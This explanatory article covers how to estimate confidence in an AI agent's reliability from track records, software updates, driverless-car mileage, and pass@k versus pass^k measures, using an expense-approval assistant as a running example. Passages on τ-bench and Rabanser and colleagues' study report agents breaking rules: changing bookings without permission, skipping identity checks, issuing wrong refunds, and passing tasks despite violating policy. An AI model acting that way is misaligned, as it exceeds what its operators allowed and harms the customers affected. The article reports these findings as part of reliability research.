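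Salako and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on how often similar changes have backfired. If the owner keeps a log of updates and sees that none of the last nine made the assistant worse, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 10/11, or 91%, that the next one won't either. She would need to have checked enough claims after each update to notice a decline.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which the conditions of use change but the software doesn't. A car that has driven itself safely through autumn and winter is about to drive in the same city in spring and summer. Difficult situations, such as rain and poor visibility, make up 14% of what it meets in winter and 9% in summer, so an assessor is 90% sure that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. For each season, she is also 80% sure that it fails in no more than one situation in 10,000. She wants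 to show that in summer it fails in no more than one situation in 1,000.

After 200 clean situations in summer, her worst-case confidence is 84.4% if she ignores the winter record and about 89.9% if she includes 1,000 clean situations from winter. Those 1,000 situations raise her confidence about as much as 120 more clean situations in summer would. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter driving can't remove her doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

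The owner can make a belief of this kind easier to defend by testing the assistant on a harder mix of claims than it will handle in live use. If it gets 0.1% of domestic claims and 10% of foreign ones wrong, as before, it would make errors on about 2% of a test set with 20% foreign claims, compared with 0.2% of claims in live use. She can expect the live rate to be lower without knowing the error rate for either kind of claim, as long as she knows that foreign claims are harder, that they are less common in live use than in the test, and that each kind of claim is as hard in the test as in live use. The argument would fail if opening the Budapest office pushed the share of foreign claims in live use above 20%.

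### Replacing the software

A change of software usually leaves more room for doubt than a change of season. Zhao and colleagues consider a car maker that wants 95% confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Its developers were already 90% sure, before any road testing, that they had made the cars 100 times safer than that. Under those assumptions, 69 million miles without a death are enough. The maker then updates the software:

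| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the developers are 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, even though the old one's 69 million miles also count in its favour. Zhao and colleagues argue against discarding the old record and assessing the new version from scratch, because the new version wouldn't then be entitled to the same initial confidence. The developers were 90% sure that the old version met their goal, but they have said only that the new one is probably no worse than the old one. If they have separate reasons to think that the new version meets the goal, they should add them to the calculation.

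More oddly, these papers show that too many old successes can lower the worst-case confidence. If the owner had 3,000 old successes instead of 300, her confidence in the new assistant before its first claim would be 26%, not 83%. An assistant with a 0.1% error rate has only a 5% chance of getting 3,000 claims right in a row, while a perfect one is certain to. The long record therefore makes the bottom row of the table more likely, where the old assistant was perfect and the new one isn't good enough. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the benefit of winter driving as levelling off, but their example stops at 1,000 winter situations. With the same stated beliefs, a far longer winter record would reduce the worst-case confidence there too.

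Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace this effect to a gap in what the assessor has specified. The owner is 90% sure that the new assistant is no worse than the old one, but she hasn't ruled out that the remaining 10% consists of cases where the old one was exceptionally good. This concern could be real, because even if new models beat old ones in nine out of ten random pairings, an exceptionally good old model will be hard to beat, and a very long clean record suggests that the owner has one.

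The effect disappears if she can defend a stronger belief: however good the old assistant was, the new one has a 90% chance of being no worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. Their standard example is a system that gains an independent safety monitor and otherwise stays the same. Barring a mistake in the design, the new system can fail dangerously only where the old one would have failed too, so it can't be worse, however good the old one was. Under this assumption, more old successes never hurt. As they accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the new failure rate $q_B$ is no more than a required bound $b$ approaches

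$$\frac{\varphi\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}}{\varphi\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-b)^{n_B}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the belief that the new system is no worse and $\varepsilon$ is the developers' goal. Before the new system has done anything ($n_B = 0$), this is simply $\varphi$. If the owner is 90% sure that an update did no harm, even an endless old record can guarantee her no more than 90% confidence in the new version. With 100 successes from the new version, the limit rises to about 96%.

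So the kind of update matters a lot. Adding a payment limit to the assistant comes close to unconditional improvement. Swapping its model for a newer one is more like replacing a component with a different one that does the same job. Even if such swaps have gone well on average, that isn't good evidence that the next one will be an improvement when the old component was unusually good.

Littlewood and colleagues show that the owner can also be too optimistic if she uses her beliefs about the old assistant's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even if she is certain that the new one is no worse. In one of their examples, an old system fails about once in 1,000 demands on average, and the new one passes 100,000 tests without a failure. Reusing the old distribution gives an expected failure rate of about one in 112,000, but the worst case is about one in 38,000. The old distribution includes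 some very high failure rates, which testing quickly rules out. In the worst case, the new system is only moderately bad where the old one would be very bad, so it is more likely to pass the tests and still fail later.

### Letting each safe period license the next

A system has to be used under new conditions before it can build a record there. The usual solution is to start small and gradually expand its use. Rushby and colleagues used this idea to explain how regulators can approve an aircraft for a few months' flying at a time. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast use can expand.

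In the conservative method, the assessor states only a prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults. She can then approve future use up to a fixed multiple of the safe use so far. If her prior is about 92% and she wants 95% confidence that nothing will go wrong, the multiple is 5, so a fleet that has driven safely for two months can continue for another ten months.

If the fleet is growing, it will use up this allowance sooner. Suppose a factory adds cars at a constant rate. After $t$ years, the total amount of driving is proportional to $t^2$, so the fleet will have done six times as much driving (the past plus five times the past) when the time since the start has grown by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$. This means that the allowance lasts for

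$$(\sqrt{6}-1)\,t \approx 1.45\,t$$

After five years, the maker has the required confidence for about another seven years. If it then doubles production, that period falls to just under six years.

Bishop and colleagues warn that this way of reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air". To be 95% confident about future use 100 times as long as past use, the assessor must have been about 95% sure from the start that the system had no dangerous faults. If future use is only half as long as past use, a prior of 72% is enough. They expect their model to suit vehicles with a narrow job in a protected place, such as self-driving trucks in a mine, much better than cars sold to the public. For public cars, they suggest a rough version that is good only for early trials. In one example, past driving supports the required confidence in three times as much future driving, so a maker could run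 one test car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 months of combined driving would then support another 39, enough for nine cars to drive for a little over four months.

The expense assistant's owner gave it a 50% chance of having no faults. After 300 successes, she can be about 89% confident that it will handle the next 150 claims correctly. If it does, she can be equally confident in the next 225, and so on, with each batch half as large as all the previous claims combined. But a wrongly approved expense claim is easier to miss than a crash, so if she stops checking, the absence of known errors in a batch is almost no evidence that the assistant made none. She could let the assistant pay each batch immediately, then check the claims at the end of the month before approving a larger batch. Her staff would get their money sooner, though she would occasionally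 have to recover an overpayment. She would also have to shrink the next batch whenever the vendor changed the model, because the calculation assumes that the system stays the same.

### The record of driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars have had to build up a record while changing both the cars and the places where they drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how much driving would show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. In the United States, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

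That is the best case, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars are only 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they are safer takes about 5 billion miles, according to Kalra and Paddock. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43, and over a much shorter distance the difference would be hard to tell from luck. Starting with strong grounds for confidence reduces the required mileage, as in the 69 million miles above, but weak grounds increase it. A maker that is only 10% sure that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 476 million miles without a death, according to Zhao and colleagues.

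Google offered 1.4 million miles of road testing as evidence at US congressional hearings. By 2020 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Even with no deaths, 20 million miles would not rule out a death rate as high as about 14 times that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven much further since.

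Human drivers would cause about one death over 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 34% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone, so a record with no deaths would be weak evidence of a lower death rate. If there are about 70 injuries for every death, human drivers would cause about 76 injuries over the same distance. A fleet that caused only 20 would almost certainly have a lower injury rate than human drivers. Its death rate might well be lower too, but not necessarily in the same proportion, since the rare crashes that kill people may have different causes from the more common ones that injure them.

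For such a comparison to be fair, a fleet that keeps to city streets in good weather should be compared with people driving cars of a similar age on the same streets in the same weather. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, consider "safer than a human driver" too superficial a test, partly because such baselines are hard to construct. They also point out that total risk can fall even as it rises for some people. Driverless cars might, for example, protect their passengers better but hit more cyclists. And a low overall crash rate doesn't excuse a car that drives negligently in a particular situation. The mileage is still relevant, but the owner of the record should break it down by place, type of crash and victim, which leaves fewer miles behind each conclusion.

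Software updates divide the record further. If a fleet covers 100 million miles with ten successive versions, the current version may have driven only a tenth of them. How much the earlier miles count depends on how sure the maker can be that each version was no worse than the one before. The same calculation applies to a new city. A company with 69 million clean miles in one city and 99% confidence that the next is no more dangerous would still have to drive about 19 million miles there. It would struggle to justify that confidence if it were moving from a dry, sunny city to a snowy one.

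A fatal crash raises the number of miles needed to demonstrate safety. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that it may also force a redesign that makes the earlier data on deaths obsolete. A recall to fix the software has a similar effect. The maker can argue that the cars are unchanged except for the removal of one known fault, so the old miles are more relevant than they would be after a complete retraining. This is reasonable only if the repair didn't introduce a new fault, and the maker needs some evidence that it didn't.

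Makers could reply to the worry about updates that many cars have a separate safety system, which doesn't learn and can stop the car. If this system prevents most serious crashes, the overall crash rate might stay roughly constant while the rest of the software changes. Zhao and colleagues accept this as a first approximation. They mention a study in which the accident rate appeared constant over time, but they don't think this is enough to justify assuming a constant rate.

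Companies testing driverless cars have also counted disengagements, the occasions when control passes to a human driver, which happen more often than crashes. The 2019 paper used 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data to forecast their future frequency, which is useful for planning tests. But fewer disengagements don't necessarily mean safer cars. As the software improves, the driver may trust it more, pay less attention, and fail to take over when necessary. A company could also improve its figures by discouraging its drivers from intervening. The expense assistant's owner would have the same problem if she judged it by how rarely her reviewers overrule it.

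Some people object to any statistical defence of driverless cars. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents the argument that a drug company can't excuse a death in a cancer drug trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling. Regulators do approve drugs on statistical evidence, even drugs that harm some patients, if the benefits are large enough. But a drug trial normally compares similar groups of patients and keeps the drug the same throughout, whereas a driverless fleet has no matched group of human drivers and its software may change several times before it has driven enough miles to judge its safety.

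## Measuring the best attempt and measuring every attempt

A driverless car never meets exactly the same traffic twice, but the owner of the expense assistant can submit the same claim as often as she likes. If she runs one restaurant bill ten times and the assistant gets it right eight times, she knows something that a single success could not have told her. Researchers usually summarise such repeated runs with one of two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. If $p$ is now the success probability on one particular task, and the attempts are independent,

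$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With one attempt, both equal $p$. With a success probability of 75% and three attempts, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%.

### Where the two measures came from

Pass@k comes from research on computer-written programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) turned pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) into working code, using test cases to search among possible translations. With up to 100 tries at compiling each program, the search raised the success rate from 25.6% to 44.7%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to measure Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and with 100 attempts each, at least one program passed the tests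 on 70.2%. One sample problem had a success probability of only 0.5% per attempt, which still gives a 39% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

The measure makes sense here because the tests identify the program that works. An improved version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when Chen and colleagues used the tests to choose a program, and 44.5% when they chose the program to which the model had given the highest average probability. The owner of the expense assistant has no such tests. If three attempts at a Hungarian bill produce €48, €84 and €480, one may well be right, but she has to read the bill to find out which.

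*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for customer service agents. The metric counts a task only if every attempt succeeds, because a customer whose refund goes wrong doesn't benefit if another attempt would have worked. The benchmark has 165 tasks set in a shop or an airline. In each task, an agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and changes orders or bookings in a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. *τ-bench* ran each task several times with the same instructions and starting database, so only the sampled messages varied.

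Anthropic accordingly recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. Princeton University's *Key Findings* similarly distinguishes systems whose output a person reviews, such as coding assistants, from systems that act alone. The expense assistant moves from the first kind to the second when its owner stops checking its work. Moderate reliability may be enough for the first kind, but a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures is unacceptable for the second.

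The two measures can also favour different settings. Chen and colleagues found that, for one of their models, a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A vendor who tunes an assistant for a high pass@100 may therefore make it worse for an owner who needs every attempt to be right.

### Estimating them from a limited number of runs

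The owner doesn't know $p$. She only knows that $C$ of her $N$ runs succeeded. Chen and colleagues and Yao and colleagues give these estimates:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of groups of $k$ runs that can be chosen from the $N$ runs. The pass^k estimate is the share of those groups in which every run succeeded, and the pass@k estimate is the share in which at least one did. Both estimates are unbiased, so if she repeated the whole test many times, each would average out to its true value.

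Eight of the ten runs on the restaurant bill succeeded. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 46.7%. Only two runs failed, so every group of three contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

The simpler formula $(C/N)^k$, which Schmid presents in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, a guide for practitioners, gives estimates that are too high on average. Here it cubes the observed pass rate of 0.8 to get 0.512. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that using this formula amounts to drawing $k$ runs from the record with replacement, so the same successful run can count two or three times.

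A smaller case shows the bias. Suppose a task's true success probability is 50%, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and the owner runs it twice:

| Successes in two runs | Chance of this result | Squared pass rate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Squaring exaggerates lucky results more than it shrinks unlucky ones, so the errors don't cancel. Cubing has the same problem. If the true probability of success on the restaurant bill were 80%, the true pass^3 would be 0.512, but the cubed pass rate would average 0.549 over many ten-run tests. For pass@k, the corresponding shortcut, $1-(1-C/N)^k$, is too low on average. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even when the number of runs was more than five times $k$.

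An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test, especially when $k$ is close to $N$. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a way of testing agents that look up information, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten, for an estimated pass^8 of 2.2%. If the agent's true success probability is 80%, its true pass^8 is 17%. Ten runs would produce an estimate of 100% about 11% of the time, 20% about 27% of the time, 2.2% about 30% of the time and zero the rest of the time. These estimates average 17%, but most of them would badly mislead anyone who saw only one. Doing many more runs than $k$ makes such large errors less likely.

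If all ten runs of a task succeed, the estimate of pass^8 is 100%, and the usual formula for its uncertainty gives zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't show that the task always succeeds. At 95% confidence, ten successes only rule out success probabilities below about 74%, so the true pass^8 could be as low as 9%. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues find in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k rankings of models are often unstable with few runs, and they recommend a Bayesian estimate of the success probability instead. With a uniform prior, ten successes in a row give an 11/19 chance, or 58%, that the next eight attempts also succeed, which seems much more reasonable than 100%.

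All these formulas assume that the attempts are independent and have the same success probability, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states explicitly for both measures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the practical condition that an earlier attempt must not change anything outside the agent that a later attempt depends on. If the expense assistant pays the restaurant bill on the first run, it may correctly reject the same bill as a duplicate on the second. The owner has to reset the payment system or use a fresh copy of it for each run.

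### Two agents that each average 80%

To score an agent on a set of tasks, researchers estimate pass^k for each task and average the results. An erratic agent might succeed 80% of the time on every task, while a patchy agent might always succeed on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success probability | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@8 | almost 100% | 80% |
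| Pass^8 | 17% | 80% |
| Chance of success on all of eight tasks drawn at random | 17% | 17% |

According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), most researchers run an agent once per task, so their published scores don't show which of the two patterns an agent follows. Raising the average pass rate to the eighth power would also hide the difference, because it gives 17% for both.

Real agents fall in between. The best agent in Yao and colleagues' original test succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been very dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Anthropic writes that pass^k falls to 0% by ten attempts while pass@k approaches 100%. That is roughly true of the erratic agent, but the patchy agent's pass^k would still be 80%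 after a thousand attempts.

An owner who can learn which tasks fail should usually prefer the patchy agent. Checking one run of each kind of claim would be enough to find the kinds it gets wrong, and she could then send those to a person, as with Assistant B's odd receipt layout. But this works only if she can recognise the difficult claims before the agent decides them. Otherwise, some employees might have every claim wrongly rejected while their colleagues never had a problem.

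Repetition helps a lot with the erratic agent, which has no group of claims that the owner could take away. Suppose each decision is either to approve or to reject, and she runs every claim twice. The two answers are both right 64% of the time, both wrong 4%, and different 32%. If she sends the disagreements to a person, who then has to check about a third of the claims, the error rate falls from 20% to 4%. If she runs each claim nine times and takes the majority answer, it will be right 98% of the time. Neither method would improve the patchy agent.

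*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary software, distinguishes such patterns by sorting tasks according to whether every run succeeded or only some did. The result depends on the number of runs per task. The erratic agent would appear to solve about half the tasks consistently with three runs, but only 17% with eight.

The same paper uses McNemar's test to see whether a change to an agent has made it more consistent. The test ignores tasks whose status stayed the same and compares the number that improved with the number that got worse. Suppose that after an update, the expense assistant becomes consistent on five more kinds of claim but inconsistent on one. If improvements and declines were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the owner should want more evidence before she concludes that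 the update helped.

### Repeats are not new tasks

Suppose the owner wants to estimate an agent's average success probability over all the tasks it might meet, but she can test only some of them. Her estimate will be off partly because of run-to-run noise and partly because she happened to pick easy or hard tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that these two sources of uncertainty add up, and Milletarì and Kundu extend the calculation to groups of tasks. If she draws $M$ tasks at random and runs each one $N$ times, the variance of the average pass rate $\bar p$ is

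$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{MN}$$

The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the truth. The first term comes from differences between tasks, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of their success probabilities. The second comes from run-to-run noise, averaged over tasks. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

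For the erratic agent, $\tau^2$ is zero and the noise term is 0.16, while for the patchy agent $\tau^2$ is 0.16 and the noise term is zero. With 20 tasks and one run each, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points for both. Running every task 20 times reduces it to 2 points for the erratic agent, but it stays at 8.9 for the patchy one because each task's extra runs give the same result as its first.

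Milletarì and Kundu simulate a case between these extremes. They give 20 tasks success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 100%, then run each task 20 times. The average pass rate is 48.25%, with a standard error of 7.3 points and an approximate 95% interval of 34% to 63%. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would understate the standard error as 2.5 points and narrow the interval to 43% to 53%. To reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, they would have needed about 400 different tasks with one run each.

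The standard error of 7.3 points applies to conclusions about the wider population of tasks. If the owner cares only about those 20 tasks, the differences between them no longer add uncertainty, and the standard error is about 2 points. More runs can make that error as small as she likes, but they don't measure performance on tasks she never tried.

Miller calculates that when success probabilities are spread evenly like this, going from one run per task to two reduces the variance by a third, and going to four reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. He found the same kind of error in tests with real models, where groups of questions were closely related. The 2,500 questions in one mathematics test are 250 problems, each translated into several languages. Accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with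 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled.

The owner may have made this mistake with her 300 claims. Suppose they were 30 kinds of claim, each repeated ten times, such as the same commuter ticket, hotel or monthly phone bill. What she can conclude depends on which future claims she has in mind.

If future cases come from the same 30 kinds in the same proportions, and repeated runs are independent, the 95% bound on the average error rate is still 1%. This holds even if error rates differ between kinds, because a clean record is most likely, for a given average, when every kind has the same error rate, and the rule of three applies to that case.

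For any one kind, she has only ten successes, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 26%. Even if the commuter ticket were wrong one time in five, ten successes out of ten would still be plausible.

If future claims will include new kinds, she can treat her 30 kinds as a random sample of all kinds, provided she didn't pick them for being easy. In the worst case, the assistant handles each kind either always correctly or always wrongly. The last nine successes of each kind then add no information, so the record counts as 30 successes instead of 300. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/30, or 10%, on the failure rate.

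If the assistant might be patchy, the roughly 150 successes she needed at $250 per missed error have to come from 150 different kinds of claim. She would learn more about unfamiliar claims by checking one claim of each kind than by checking ten of each of 30 kinds, though the repeated checks would be better at exposing an erratic assistant.

### What pass^k leaves out

Pass^8 describes eight attempts at the same task, but *AgentWorld* interprets its 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. Users seldom bring identical tasks. If outcomes are independent, the chance that eight users with randomly chosen tasks all succeed depends only on the average success probability. It is 17% for both the erratic and the patchy agent, even though the patchy agent's pass^8 is 80%. Averaged over a set of tasks, the true pass^k is never lower than the chance of success on $k$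 different tasks drawn from that set, and can be much higher. To predict next month's claims, an owner should therefore use the average success probability, with each kind of claim weighted by how often it occurs. Pass^k is more relevant to an employee who submits the same commuter ticket every month and wants it paid every time.

Like reliability in the engineers' sense, pass^k doesn't measure how bad a failure is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports give success across runs, error frequency and error severity as separate figures instead of one combined score. It also recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards.

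Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass a task in their benchmark despite breaking the shop's policy. For example, it can process a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass because the final database is correct. An agent could therefore pass eight out of eight attempts and break the policy in every one.

Repeating an identical request doesn't show what happens when the wording changes. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested agents on reworded instructions, instructions translated into another language and back, and instructions with irrelevant text added. They also changed the working environment, such as by renaming variables in a program or altering the date format in a database. They found that agents that coped with changed instructions were often brittle when the environment changed. Princeton University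 reports nearly the reverse. Most models coped well with changes to the structure of the environment but differed a lot in their sensitivity to rewording. The two groups used different tasks and made different changes, so the owner can't tell from either result which weakness her assistant has. She could submit the same restaurant bill ten times, varying the angle of the photograph, the wording of the note and the format of the date. If the assistant does worse on these than on ten identical copies, the test with identical copies overstated how consistent it will be in use.

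## What repeated runs show about current models

In 2024, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at τ-bench's shop tasks, but its pass^8 was less than 25%. GPT-4o is long out of date, and newer agents do much better on single attempts. They also seem to have become more consistent, though by less, and not on every kind of task.

### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could and left reasoning models, which have no such setting, at their providers' defaults. Setting the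 temperature to zero may overstate the models' consistency, since some need a higher temperature to be most accurate.

The paper has 12 measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts. Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when instructions are reworded, tools fail or data formats change. Predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its results, and safety covers whether an agent breaks rules and how much harm that could do. The overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% could still have a good average.

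For a track record, the most relevant measure is outcome consistency. If $s$ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded, the task's score is

$$(2s-1)^2$$

Outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if four of them do, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Failing every time also scores 1, so the average means little without the success rate. Occasional failures lower it sharply, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on each task would score only about 0.71.

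Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low across all 15 models, and that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so again. Agents were better at choosing the same kinds of action from run to run than at doing them in the same order. Their use of computing power also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of tackling a task, though some of that consistency may come from repeatedly failing the same tasks.

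This version of the paper corrects the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier draft, in which several readers had spotted a mistake. The tables on the group's website appear to use a different rule from the corrected one. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers 13 agents, every outcome score matches a whole number of 26ths. That is what one would get by counting a task only if all its runs agreed. Read that way, the scores are still useful, because together with the success rates they limit how many tasks an agent can have passed every time. Four of the agents compare as follows:

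| Average success rate | Tasks with the same outcome in all five runs | Tasks passed in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 20 of 26 | 17 to 20 |
| 80.8% | 17 of 26 | 14 to 17 |
| 78.5% | 13 of 26 | 10 to 13 |
| 59.2% | 17 of 26 | 9 to 13 |

The best agent therefore passed between 65% and 77% of the tasks on all five attempts. If it had been equally good at every task, that figure would have been about 40%, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. The agent in the third row averaged less than five points lower but passed at most half of the tasks on all five attempts. The agent in the bottom row looks as consistent as the one with 80.8%, but only because there were at least four tasks it failed on every attempt.

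These differences are rough estimates because there were only 26 tasks. Comparing them with GPT-4o's 2024 result is even rougher, because that result came from shop tasks and eight attempts. Even so, passing two-thirds or more of the tasks every time looks like real progress.

### When the answer key is wrong

The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of them because other researchers had found wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous requests. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page, which gives results for all 50, no agent succeeded more than 59% of the time. The best agent reached 83% on the corrected set of 26. The average across the 13 listed agents was 44% on the full set and 62% on the corrected one. An agent can't do well on a task whose official answer is wrong, though some of the faulty tasks may also have been harder than the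 rest.

The average share of tasks with the same outcome in every run was 52% on both sets. This makes sense because a good agent fails every time when the answer key is wrong, which lowers its average success rate and pass^k but leaves it looking consistent. An ambiguous request can make outcomes vary, because the agent may interpret it differently from run to run and only one interpretation matches the key.

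Faulty answer keys also make an agent look overconfident when it solves a task, reports high confidence, and is marked wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence matched their results noticeably better once the faulty tasks were removed.

Mistakes in answer keys matter more as agents improve. Suppose an agent gives the right answer 99% of the time, and 1% of the answer keys are wrong. About half of its recorded failures would be correct answers marked wrong. The expense assistant's owner has the same problem if a reviewer works from last year's travel policy and marks a correct approval as an error. A single error means she needs roughly 170 more successes, so she has good reason to check that the error is real.

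She should be just as suspicious of the successes, though. If she rechecks only the claims marked wrong, she will remove false errors from the record but leave false successes. Checking a random sample of both would avoid this.

### Rewording, confidence and broken rules

Rabanser and colleagues tested sensitivity to wording by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction. Most of the recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request in τ-bench leads to only a few valid sequences of actions however a customer phrases it, whereas a small misreading of a research question in GAIA can send an agent on a different search. An assistant that can only approve a claim or send it back is probably closer to the airline case.

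Agents handled technical faults comparatively well. When the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, through errors such as timeouts and malformed replies, most agents recovered. The researchers warn that they tested only a small part of what can change around an agent in real use.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Such ratings are calibrated if tasks rated 80% succeed about 80% of the time, and they discriminate if successes get higher ratings than failures. If the expense assistant gets 10% of claims wrong and reports 90% confidence on every claim, its ratings are perfectly calibrated but don't help the owner decide which claims to check.

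Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Princeton reports discrimination on the original 50 airline tasks as how often an agent gave a higher confidence rating to a task it had passed than to one it had failed. The results range from 44% to 67%, and guessing would give 50%. Faulty answer keys probably account for some of this weakness. Still, an owner who plans to check only low-confidence claims should first find out how many known errors that rule would have caught.

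Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the full record of each attempt and look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was a wrong amount of money, usually an incorrect charge or refund, which is the error the owner of an expense assistant fears most. The rates are approximate because GPT-4o can misjudge a record.

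### Why identical runs differ at temperature zero

Runs at temperature zero can differ because computers round as they add, so the result depends on how the numbers are grouped. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

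In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab showed that this variation between runs arises mainly because the number of requests a server handles together changes, on ordinary processors as well as on specialised chips. Most people who knew about the variation had blamed the chips, which do many calculations in parallel and may finish them in an unpredictable order. But Willison reports that the operation that would make the order unpredictable is usually absent when a model processes text.

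Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All the outputs matched when the calculations were designed to give the same result whatever the batch size, but this added about 34% overhead. Morph sells code-editing models and has a commercial interest in the subject.

If the owner runs a receipt ten times in a row on a quiet night, the server load may be similar each time, so the ten results could be more alike than results from different days. Spreading the runs over a working week would be a better test.

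Making the outputs identical wouldn't make them correct. If the assistant misreads a receipt under fixed conditions, it would make the same mistake every time. Its mistakes would be easier to reproduce and investigate, but processing the receipt twice would no longer expose them.

### How a small difference grows

In an agent, a tiny change in the scores can matter even if it first swaps only one word for a synonym, because the words that follow depend on that word, and so do the agent's actions and their results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, traces this process on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent has to edit a program to solve each one, and automated tests check the result.

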